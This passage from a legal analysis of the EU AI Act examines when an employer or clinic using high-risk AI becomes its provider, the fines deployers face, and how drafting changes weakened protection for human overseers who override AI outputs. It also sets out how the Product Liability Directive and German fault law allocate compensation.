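| Changes a setting outside that range | The employer sets the cut-off at 95 | Departs from the instructions and may make the employer the provider |
| Uses the system for a new purpose | The employer ranks its own staff for promotion | Departs from the instructions and probably makes the employer the provider if the new use is high-risk |

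An employer can generally read some applications without the software, because Article 26 does not oblige it to use the software at all. But if it ignores a whole class of outputs, its duties depend on why. An employer that ignores scores for foreign degrees because it receives only three such applications a year has no further duty. If it ignores them because the software seems to undervalue these degrees, it has identified a possible risk to applicants' rights and may have to report it and suspend the system. It can't work around the fault without telling anyone while other customers continue to rely on the same scores.

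Changing a setting within the range documented in the manual is the easiest case under Article 26(1), but the employer remains responsible for its choice. For example, a cut-off score of 60 may exclude far more older applicants than one of 55, and discrimination law may forbid one of them even if both are within the documented range.

### When disagreement turns a deployer into a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The paper was written for the think tank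 CERRE, in a series supported by members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Whether a change is a substantial modification therefore depends partly on what the conformity assessment covered. If the provider assessed the software for cut-offs between 50 and 80, a cut-off of 60 is not a substantial modification. The instructions help the employer check this, because Article 13 requires them to list the changes that the provider determined in advance. A cut-off of 95 is outside the assessed range, but it is a substantial modification only if it also affects compliance, for example because the software becomes much less accurate for some groups at the top of the scale. Otherwise, the employer has departed from the instructions but remains a deployer.

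Schnurr gives a similar example. A retailer buys software that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. The purpose has changed, and the original assessment covered neither the new data nor the new feature. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

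He finds the answer less certain when the retailer makes only one change:

- it uses the software for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs;
- it retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift performance between demographic groups;
- it changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own configuration screen.

The last case shows that a setting isn't necessarily within the instructions just because it is available on the screen. The vendor may have provided a slider without testing every position, and moving it can change the system's risks even if nobody has touched the code or training data. An employer that relies on the slider should check whether the manual documents a range for it.

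Providers can influence how often such problems arise because, as Schnurr points out, they choose how broadly to define their initial assessment. A broad assessment costs the provider more but leaves customers free to adjust the software, while a narrow one passes the cost of any change on to them. The question will not come up with much off-the-shelf software. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), substantial modification is generally not an option for tools with a specific function.

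The better view is that an employer remains a deployer if it merely drops the second review of rejections. Schnurr includes changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risk profile and so affect its compliance. Read broadly, this could make the employer the provider. But the Act requires a change to the AI system, and the employer has changed only its staff's routine. It has breached Article 26(1), which covers this kind of departure from the instructions. The answer may differ if the employer also disables a function that holds rejections back until a second person confirms them.

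#### Using the system for something else

An employer can use a system for a new purpose without changing it technically. If it uses a chatbot to rank CVs, Article 25(1)(c) can make it the chatbot's provider, but that rule covers only systems that were not high-risk before. If the software was already high-risk, the employer becomes its provider only by making a substantial modification.

That wording leaves a gap. Suppose an employer uses its recruitment software, unaltered, to rank staff for promotion. The purpose has changed, but it is unclear whether the employer has changed the system itself. Schnurr thinks one can assume that a shift from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial. This fits the aim of the rule, since nobody has assessed the software for promotions. A court that required a change to the system itself could decide the opposite. The employer would then remain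 a deployer, but would still breach Article 26(1) by using the software outside its intended purpose.

An employer does not become a provider if the new use falls outside the high-risk categories. For example, an employer that uses the ranking software to pick speakers for a staff conference departs from the instructions, but the system probably no longer serves a high-risk purpose.

It is harder to say whether misuse by individual employees makes the employer a provider. The European Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. A recruiter who once runs an internal candidate through the recruitment software has misused it, but it would be excessive to treat the employer as having created a new high-risk system. Misuse can also become routine. In another of Schnurr's examples, human resources staff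 use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates systematically, although management never decided to use it for recruitment. He considers it unclear when this makes the employer a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

#### What the new role involves

A deployer that becomes a provider takes on the provider's duties and keeps its own, because it still uses the system. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must normally cooperate with the new one. There is an exception for makers that rule out high-risk uses, but a vendor that sold its software as high-risk recruitment software cannot sensibly use it. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the vendor about a modification, so the vendor may not know that it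 has to help.

A contract with the vendor offers little protection to a deployer that substantially modifies a system or uses it for a new purpose. Article 25 refers to contractual arrangements only for a company that puts its own name on somebody else's system, so a clause that makes the vendor responsible for substantial modifications or new purposes would not bind the authority.

One advantage of becoming the provider is that the employer writes the instructions. It can lawfully set a cut-off of 95 if it assesses the system at that setting, documents the result and meets the other requirements. For recruitment software, it can carry out the conformity assessment itself. This is still considerable work, and most employers that just dislike a setting will find it easier to ask the vendor to change the documented range.

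### How large can a fine be?

Under the current text of Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so an employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million.

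For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum fine is the *lower* figure. A small employer with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but are not yet large. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

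According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the percentage applies to the whole group's turnover. A subsidiary with sales of €20 million in a group with sales of €5 billion could therefore be fined up to €150 million.

A deployer that becomes a provider takes on many more duties, and the maximum fine for breaching them is the same. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same rule for smaller companies. An employer that dropped the second review and then tells the authority that it followed the manual could be fined for that false statement as well.

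These are ceilings, and an authority need not impose a fine at all. Member states can also provide for warnings and non-monetary measures. In deciding whether to fine and how much, the authority must consider all relevant circumstances. Article 99(7) lists the following among them:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered;
- the company's size, and any money it gained or saved through the breach;
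- whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and how far it was responsible in view of the measures it had taken;
- whether it reported the breach, cooperated with the authority and tried to limit the harm;
- fines it has already received for the same infringement, or under other laws for the same conduct.

These factors can lead to different penalties for two employers that both skip a second review required by the manual. An employer that drops the review to save staff time acts intentionally, saves money and may affect thousands of applicants. Another suspends it for a week because both trained reviewers are ill, holds back the rejections in the meantime and informs the vendor. The second employer has a good case for a warning or no penalty.

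Public employers have the same duties under Article 26 as private ones, but they may escape fines altogether. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine its public bodies. A city council and a private company that use the same software in the same way may therefore face different consequences, and so may two city councils in different countries. Fines for EU institutions have a separate, much lower cap, which CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure* puts at €750,000 for breaches other than prohibited practices.

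### Is a faulty manual a defence?

An employer that follows a faulty manual often does not breach Article 26(1). Suppose a vendor writes in the manual that its software works for nursing jobs, but never tested it on nurses. An employer that uses the software to rank nurses has followed the instructions, as Article 26(1) requires. The vendor has breached Article 13, which requires correct information, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

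The employer loses this protection once it has reason to suspect a risk. The duty in Article 26(5) applies to deployers that use the system as instructed, so having followed the instructions is no defence for breaching it. Whether the employer had to act depends on the information it had. Complaints from applicants, a pattern of overrides or an internal test can all give it reason to act. An employer that avoids looking for such problems breaches its duty to monitor.

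Some breaches fall between these cases because the manual helped to cause them. For instance, a vendor might write in the manual that recruiters need no training to use the software. An employer that believes this may appoint overseers who lack the competence that Article 26(2) requires. That duty does not depend on the manual, so the employer has probably breached it. Its reliance on the vendor could prevent a fine or only reduce it, depending on whether the Act allows fines without fault.

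The Act's text can be read either way on whether authorities may fine a deployer that was not at fault. Article 99 mentions intent and negligence only as factors for the authority to consider. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, expressly requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The contrast suggests that authorities may fine a deployer without finding fault, in which case relying on the provider's instructions could only reduce the fine.

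The CJEU's case law on data protection suggests the opposite. Like Article 99 of the AI Act, the GDPR lists intent and negligence only among the factors for setting a fine. Yet in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the court held that authorities may impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement. If the court read Article 99 the same way, an employer that reasonably relied on the manual could not be fined.

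The second reading seems more likely, because the two lists of factors are so similar and the fines are so high. But it would help fewer employers than one might expect. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the court considered a company at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually knew. Article 26(2) expressly requires trained overseers, so an employer can hardly claim that a vendor's assurance left it unaware of that duty. An employer can more convincingly claim to have relied on the vendor for technical matters that only the vendor could know, such as how the software handles a certain file format, because it may have had no way of discovering the vendor's error.

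An employer can also break the rules by departing from a flawed instruction. Suppose it discovers that the recommended cut-off excludes many qualified older applicants, and it makes the selection fairer by moving the cut-off outside the documented range. Article 26(1) has no exception for good reasons, and Article 26(5) required the employer to suspend the system and report the problem. The employer could argue that discrimination law obliged it to act and that Article 26(3) preserves that obligation. This argument is weak if the employer could have met the obligation by switching the ranking off and reading the CVs. It is stronger where stopping the system would endanger people, as with software that prioritises emergency calls. Even if the argument fails, the employer's motive, the absence of harm and a prompt report to the authority would all favour a low fine or none.

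## What did earlier drafts say about disagreeing without fear of consequences?

A European Commission draft of January 2021 would have required providers to plan for overseers who could reject an output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission's official proposal, published three months later, omitted those words, and they do not appear in the Act. Later versions instead required deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. A recruiter who fears a reprimand for departing from an AI system's ranking of candidates must therefore rely on what "authority" and "support" mean in Article 26(2), or on other laws.

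### The leaked draft

The January draft became public shortly before the official proposal. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the subscription news service POLITICO Pro published it first, and the technology site TechCrunch republished it on 14 April 2021. It was clearly unfinished, with some passages in square brackets as options and a note to recheck the recitals once the articles were settled.

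Article 11 of the draft divided oversight measures into technical and organisational ones. The technical measures concerned the controls, such as a stop button and a way to disregard, correct, override or reverse an output. The organisational measures concerned the people who would use those controls. The provider had to identify measures that would give overseers the competence, expertise, training and authority to carry out their role. "As appropriate to the circumstances", these had to ensure in particular that overseers:

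- fully understood the system's capacities and limitations, and could detect anomalies as soon as possible;
- had the expertise to operate the system and could intervene in a timely and meaningful way;
- did not rely on its output automatically or too much;
- could interpret the output correctly;
- could decline to use the system, or set aside what it produced, in a given case "without any reason to fear negative consequences".

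The provider had to describe these measures in the instructions for use. Article 18(1) required the deployer, which drafts before 2023 called the "user", to follow the instructions and take all the measures the provider indicated for the remaining risks. Article 18(2) only let deployers add compatible measures of their own, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite it as the source of the duty in Article 18(1).

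Under these rules, the vendor of the CV-ranking software might have written in its manual that employers must not count overrides against recruiters in appraisals. An employer that counted them anyway would have breached Article 18(1). The words "any reason to fear" also covered more than actual punishment. For example, a manager who circulates a monthly list of the recruiters who depart most often from the ranking gives them a reason not to override the next one, even without punishing anyone.

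The protection reached the recruiter only through the vendor's manual, so if the vendor left the measure out, the employer had no such measure to follow, even though the vendor had breached Article 11. A vendor also knows little about its customers' pay, appraisals and disciplinary rules, so it would probably have written something general. The draft also did not specify who the negative consequences would come from. A rejected applicant could still sue even if the employer followed an instruction in the manual not to reprimand the recruiter.

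Read literally, the phrase even covered overrides made out of favouritism, though a court would probably have limited it to honest attempts at oversight.

### The official proposal of April 2021

The leaked draft had listed the decision not to use a system as an organisational matter and the override as a technical one. The European Commission's official proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), combined the two lists and put both options in a single item of Article 14. That item used almost the same words as today's Article 14(4)(d) and left out the phrase about fear.

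The proposal also weakened other organisational wording. The leaked draft required measures to ensure that overseers did not rely too much on the output, whereas the proposal only required measures that enabled them to remain aware of the tendency to do so. The proposal also moved the need for competence, training and authority from the article to recital 48, where it was no longer binding.

Article 29 of the proposal required deployers to follow the provider's instructions, but it preserved "the user's discretion in organising its own resources and activities" when they implemented the provider's oversight measures. Because the provider no longer had to plan for overseers' fear of consequences, the instructions might include no measures on this for deployers to implement.

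The proposal was stricter on deployers in one respect. Article 18 of the leaked draft had required them to monitor the system for evident anomalies or irregularities. Article 29(4) of the proposal also required them to inform the provider or distributor and suspend the system if using it as instructed might create a risk. The employer therefore had to act on its own doubts about the software, but the proposal dropped the only wording that protected individual disagreement by the recruiter.

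### Two early critiques

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the change a "volte-face". They found it strange that the proposal placed no direct duty of human oversight on deployers, who only had to follow the provider's instructions. A provider willing to take a legal risk could ask for very little oversight, and its customers would not be liable for doing no more. For example, a vendor that advertises its software as labour-saving might ask only that a recruiter look at the monthly totals. An employer that did so would have followed the instructions even if it never examined a single ranking.

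The vendor would still have risked breaching Article 14. But because most vendors would have assessed their own software, an authority might have discovered the thin instructions only after the software ranked thousands of applicants. The criticism was therefore sound, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledged that the duties to follow the manual and monitor the system extended some liability to deployers.

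The leaked draft had much the same structural flaw, because the deployer's oversight duties again came from the manual. But it required the provider to address the organisation as well as the software. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the leaked requirements resembled 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities. Those guidelines call for reviewers with the "authority and competence" to do the job, which software design cannot supply.

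In *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, the labour law scholar De Stefano (2021) considered how the same words would affect employees. He wrote the blog post about the leaked draft and updated it when the official proposal appeared. He thought the leaked wording might not adequately prevent employers from disciplining overseers, because it contained no explicit workplace protection. He also wanted managers and supervisors to have specialised training and powers to deal with these systems' effects at work. For instance, a shift manager who rejects a recommendation to dismiss a courier needs to understand employment law as well as the software, and must be able to keep the courier on.

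He thought the official proposal was worse because it no longer even mentioned the need to prevent fear of negative consequences. He called this "certainly not enough to ensure effective human oversight".

De Stefano was right that the leaked phrase would have been hard for an employee to use. An employer that wants to punish a recruiter for overriding the ranking can usually give another reason, such as slow work or a disappointing hire. Article 11 had no rule on who would have to prove the real reason and no remedy for the recruiter. But the phrase would still have put a written rule in the manual, which an authority could have checked and a recruiter could have cited in a dispute under national law.

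### Why did the Commission remove the phrase?

The documents show roughly when the words were removed, but not why. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, and De Stefano, all noted the removal without giving a reason.

It is also unclear when the Commission cut the phrase. Foo (2021), in *EU set to ratchet up AI fines to 6% of turnover*, reported for Reuters on 20 April that a revised Commission document had raised the maximum fine from the previously proposed 4% of turnover to 6%. The Commission therefore revised the text between the January draft and the official proposal, and could have cut the phrase at any point in those three months. The higher fines and the new duty to suspend a risky system suggest that it was not simply softening the whole law.

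The Commission may have deleted the duty because it did not want to make providers responsible for something they could not control. A software vendor has no say in how its customers discipline their staff, so it can hardly ensure that a recruiter has nothing to fear. But the Commission could have addressed that problem by moving the duty to the deployer.

We can only guess why the phrase was dropped, but the legal basis may also have mattered. The proposal rested mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the single market. Article 114(2) excludes provisions on the rights and interests of employed persons. A rule against disciplining employees might have looked too much like employment law, although the leaked draft had framed it as a duty on providers. Or the drafters may have lost the phrase when they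 merged the two lists, or thought it unnecessary once overseers could reject an output.

### The Council separates the provider's duties from the deployer's

The member states' governments began revising the proposal in 2021. In January 2022 France, which then held the Council presidency, circulated new wording for Articles 8 to 15 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Commission had required oversight measures to enable people to do certain things. The French text required the provider to supply the system in a way that enabled overseers to do them, "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances".

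The French Presidency said it wanted to clarify that the technical requirements fell on the provider, and to ensure that they were "not too excessive". It added that it had dealt with some comments about the deployer's side of human oversight in a new version of Article 29, which it would present later. This shows that the governments thought organisational questions belonged in Article 29, though it does not explain what the Commission had done the year before. Whether an employer punishes overrides is an organisational question, so Article 29 would have been the natural place for the lost phrase.

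France presented a complete compromise text in June 2022, and the Czech Presidency then drafted several more versions. In November, the governments' permanent representatives unanimously agreed to put the last version to ministers. The Council of the European Union adopted it as its negotiating position, or "general approach", in December.

The new Article 29(1a) required deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 29(4) also required them to "implement human oversight", where the Commission had mentioned only monitoring. These were the first duties deployers had concerning their overseers that did not depend on the vendor's manual. An employer would have had to give the recruiter authority even if the vendor had written nothing about the recruiter's powers.

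The phrase about negative consequences did not reappear. The Council also kept the clause giving deployers discretion to organise their own resources, and extended it to cover the new duty. An employer could therefore have argued that it was free to decide how recruiters exercised their authority, including whether managers reviewed each override afterwards.

Another addition let any person with reason to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. A recruiter could have used it to report an employer that gave its overseers no real authority. The market surveillance authority would have handled the complaint under its own procedures, but the provision did not protect the recruiter's job.

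### Parliament turns the "user" into a "deployer"

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote. The amendments replaced the word "user" with "deployer", which makes it clearer that the term means the organisation that uses a system, not, for example, an applicant filling in an online form.

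The amendments, published beside the Commission's wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, added an Article 4a with general principles for all AI systems. One principle, "human agency and oversight", meant that AI should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and remain under appropriate human control. Providers and deployers would have had to make their best efforts to follow the principles. For high-risk systems, however, Article 4a(2) referred back to requirements and duties elsewhere in the law, so the principle would have given an overseer no additional protection.

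The new Article 4b required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. AI literacy could help a recruiter recognise a wrong ranking, but it could not help them deal with a manager who objected to overriding it.

Parliament also strengthened the rules on overseers. Its version of Article 14 required them to have the necessary support and authority, and its Article 29 required deployers to ensure that overseers were competent, qualified and trained and had the resources they needed. Deployers would also have had to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system at work. Parliament did not restore the phrase about negative consequences.

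The 2023 draft left workplace discipline largely to other law. Under Recital 2d, as it appears in Bird & Bird's *Reading Version of the Current Draft of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the regulation should not affect EU social policy law or national labour law, including the rules on the relationship between employers and workers. The recital cited Article 114(2) of the Treaty, the same limit that may have concerned the Commission in 2021. The regulation also should not prevent the Commission from proposing specific legislation on workers affected by AI.

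### What survived in the final text

In March 2024, the European Parliament approved the text it had agreed with the Council, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. Article 26(2) combines the Council's list of competence, training and authority with the "support" that Parliament had wanted. Article 26(3) keeps the deployer's freedom to organise the provider's oversight measures.

| Version | What the provider had to give deployers | What the deployer had to do for its overseers | Wording on negative consequences |
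| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked draft, January 2021 | Controls, and instructions on the overseers' competence, training and authority | Take the measures in the instructions | Overseers must have no reason to fear them |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | A system that people can oversee, and instructions on oversight measures | Carry out the measures in the instructions | None |
| Council position, December 2022 | The same, as far as appropriate and proportionate | Choose people with competence, training and authority | None |
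| Parliament position, June 2023 | Much the same as in the Council position | Ensure competence, qualifications and training, and provide resources | None |
| Final Act, 2024 | Much the same as in the Council position | Choose people with competence, training and authority, and support them | None |

Article 26(2) largely meets the main criticism by Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. An employer can no longer defend an untrained or powerless overseer by pointing out that the manual asked for nothing better. But the Act still lets the provider decide much of what oversight involves. If the manual asks only for a monthly look at the totals, an employer could give that task to a highly trained recruiter who has full authority over the rankings but never sees them. The employer would have a good argument that it had complied with Article 26(2), although the provider might have breached Article 14.

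The Act partly meets De Stefano's call for training and powers. It requires both, but does not specifically require training in how these systems affect people at work. His main concern, discipline by the employer, remains. Whether Article 26(2) gives any protection against it depends on what the word "authority" covers.

The leaked draft can support either answer. It mentioned authority in one sentence and freedom from fear in another, which suggests that authority did not automatically include freedom from fear. An employer could add that the Commission kept authority and deleted freedom from fear. Yet the draft linked the two sentences with "in particular", which could mean that freedom from fear was one example of what overseers needed to have the competence and authority for their role. On that reading, deleting the example did not change what authority means.

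A court should not give the deletion much weight. The January draft was an internal Commission document that never entered the legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council amended the April proposal, which did not contain the phrase, so the phrase's absence from the final Act does not show that they rejected it.

The purpose of Article 26(2) is a better guide. An employer that cuts a recruiter's bonus for every departure from the ranking has not given that recruiter the authority to depart from it. A reprimand for a careless decision is different, because authority to decide does not normally include immunity from criticism. A harder case is an employer that investigates every override that leads to a poor hire but never investigates poor hires from the top of the ranking. It doesn't punish overriding itself, but its recruiters will soon learn that agreeing with the software is safer.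 The requirement of "support" counts against this practice, though the Act doesn't define that word either.

Even if the deployer breaches Article 26(2), the Act gives the recruiter no right to compensation or to have a reprimand withdrawn, so the recruiter would have to seek any personal remedy under other law.

De Stefano complained that neither the leaked draft nor the proposal gave trade unions and employers' organisations any role. Article 26(7) of the final Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, which is less than the consultation Parliament had sought. He also feared that the regulation would override stricter national labour laws and become a "ceiling" on protection. Article 2(11) removes much of that danger by allowing national rules that protect workers better. A national parliament could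 therefore forbid employers to penalise recruiters for overriding a ranking in good faith, which would restore much of what the Commission deleted in 2021 for that country's workers.

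## Who pays compensation when someone is harmed?

The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not decide who compensates a victim. Its checks and penalties are meant to prevent damage and do not compensate the injured person, according to the preamble to a redraft of another law that the Council of the EU circulated in July 2024. Generally, the provider pays under product liability law if the system was defective, and the deployer pays under national fault rules or a contract if it or its staff were careless. Both can be liable for the same injury. None of these rules makes a deployer liable merely for disagreeing with the system.

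Compensation is easiest to explain with a case of physical injury. Suppose a clinic's emergency department uses software to sort patients by urgency. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists emergency triage systems. The company that sells it is the provider, the clinic is the deployer, and the triage nurse is the overseer.

### Product liability is aimed at the provider

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Under it, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if it took every care. Software counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and a provider under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's product or develops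 a product for its own use. A hospital that writes its own triage software can therefore be liable as the manufacturer.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if no such company can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Under this directive, the patient cannot sue a clinic that only uses the software, even if the clinic used it badly.

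The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. An applicant who missed out on a job because of a biased CV ranking therefore has no claim against the software company under the directive.

In Germany, that applicant would claim compensation from the employer. Under the General Equal Treatment Act, an employer that discriminates must pay for non-material harm even if it was not at fault. The payment is capped at three months' salary if the applicant would not have been hired even without the discrimination. The applicant has to prove facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. The claim is the same whether the recruiter followed the ranking or overrode it.

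#### What makes software defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output doesn't prove a defect. Suppose triage software misses two heart attacks in every hundred, and experienced nurses miss five. A patient whose heart attack the software missed can hardly argue that the public was entitled to expect perfection. The argument that the software is defective is much stronger if it misses two in a hundred among men and twelve in a hundred among women, or if the manufacturer promised in its brochure that it would miss none.

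A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as an operator's lapse of concentration. A provider whose manual tells nurses to question every output may therefore still be liable if it could foresee that a tired nurse would accept an output without questioning it.

Under Article 13, the provider's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else also contributed to the injury. If defective software classified a patient as able to wait, and an attentive nurse would have noticed the error and could have overridden it, the provider still owes the patient full compensation. It may then try to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce what the provider owes.

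The provider is not liable if the software was sound and only the clinic's use of it caused the injury. For example, the clinic may have used the software on a six-year-old when it was sold for use on adults. Even then, the patient could argue that this mistake was foreseeable and that the software should have prompted the clinic for the patient's age.

A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence for some products. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract. Patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which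 company was liable. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard for someone who has never seen the software, so Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose;
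- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut all these presumptions.

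The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act. Software that gives nurses no way to change a grade breaches Article 14, so a patient injured by a wrong grade could ask the court to presume a defect. For Annex III systems, the patient can do this only from December 2027, when the high-risk requirements start. Until then the patient has to rely on other safety law, such as the rules on medical devices.

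#### Getting hold of the evidence

A patient who makes the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. But the clinic also has important evidence, because it keeps logs and knows what the nurse saw and did. If the patient sues only the provider, the directive does not require the clinic to disclose anything, because it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The AI Act also gives injured people no right to see the logs it requires.

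Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by giving some people a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

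A patient might learn from an Article 86 explanation that the software had graded her as able to wait and that the nurse had accepted the grade without examining her, which may be enough to decide whom to sue. She would not learn how often the software makes such mistakes, because Article 86 covers the decision and not the provider's test results. It is doubtful whether the right applies when the nurse overrode the software, since the clinic could say that it did not base its decision on the output. A patient injured by an override may therefore have less access to an explanation than one injured because the nurse followed the software. In Germany, patients can also inspect their medical records under section 630g of the Civil Code, whether or not the software influenced the decision.

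### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

A clinic becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the provider's control and then puts it into service. The directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law, which for high-risk AI uses the AI Act's definition. Suppose the clinic retrains the software on its own patients' data, in a way the provider never planned or assessed, and the software becomes less accurate for older people. An older patient who is injured as a result can sue the clinic without proving that it was careless. The clinic can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part that its modification did not affect.

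Public funding is unlikely to protect it, because the preamble treats products made for publicly funded services as part of a commercial activity.

If the provider authorised the modification or consented to it, the product remains within the provider's control, and the clinic does not become the manufacturer. A clinic that wants to change a threshold therefore has good reason to get the provider's consent in writing. A slider in the settings menu may not count as consent, because under the preamble, at least for added components, making a change technically possible is not enough.

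An override cannot make the clinic a manufacturer, since it does not modify the software.

### Which countries are ready?

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Germany is ready with an entirely new act, proposed in a government bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post on an Austrian business blog, reports that parliament passed the act on 8 October and that it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Austria is late. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and was open for comment until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill as of 4 December.

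The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If Austria misses the deadline, a patient there will have to rely on the old national act. The courts must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. The patient might also claim damages from the state for its delay.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules treated standalone software as a product. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from an update or the system's continued learning. Triage software that a clinic bought in 2024 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

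### Fault: the example of Germany

The directive leaves national claims based on fault or contract intact, and these are the claims that someone who is harmed can bring against an ordinary deployer. They differ between countries. In Germany, a patient can sue the clinic under the treatment contract, which requires care that meets generally recognised professional standards. The patient can also sue in tort under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, which makes anyone who negligently injures another person's body or health pay for the damage.

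Negligence means failing to take the care that the situation requires. With the help of a medical expert, the court asks what a competent emergency department would have done. The instructions for use are evidence of this, but not conclusive. If the manual excludes children because the provider tested the software only on adults, a clinic that uses it on a child will struggle to show that it was careful. Ignoring an instruction about the format of monthly reports matters much less, because it has little to do with patient safety. A clinic that follows the manual can still be negligent, for example if a nurse leaves a patient struggling to breathe in the waiting room because the software gave a low grade.

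#### Is a breach of Article 26 enough?

Section 823(2) of the Civil Code also imposes liability for the culpable breach of a law meant to protect other people. If Article 26 of the AI Act is such a law, the patient can rely directly on the clinic's failure to appoint a trained overseer or suspend a dangerous system. This would help people with purely financial losses even more, because section 823(1) does not normally cover such losses. One example is a borrower who had to take a more expensive loan because a bank misused a credit-scoring system.

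The AI Act leaves its enforcement to public authorities and contains no rule on compensation, which counts against this reading. But in 2023 the CJEU decided, in a case about Mercedes-Benz diesel cars, that EU rules on vehicle approval also protect individual buyers. Germany's highest civil court then accepted that buyers could claim damages under section 823(2). The duty to suspend a system that endangers people looks at least as protective as those rules, while the duty to keep logs is less likely to support a claim. The courts will probably have to consider each duty in Article 26 separately.

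The patient must also show that the breach caused the injury. If the clinic dropped a second nurse's review that the manual required, for example, the patient must show that the second nurse would have changed the grade in time. German medical law makes proof easier for patients. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, the court presumes causation after a gross treatment error, or if the person who gave the treatment was not qualified to give it. If the clinic did not record an essential medical step, the court presumes that nobody took it. If a nurse overrides the software after a careful examination but writes nothing down, the clinic may therefore be unable to prove that the examination took place.

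#### The clinic answers for its nurse

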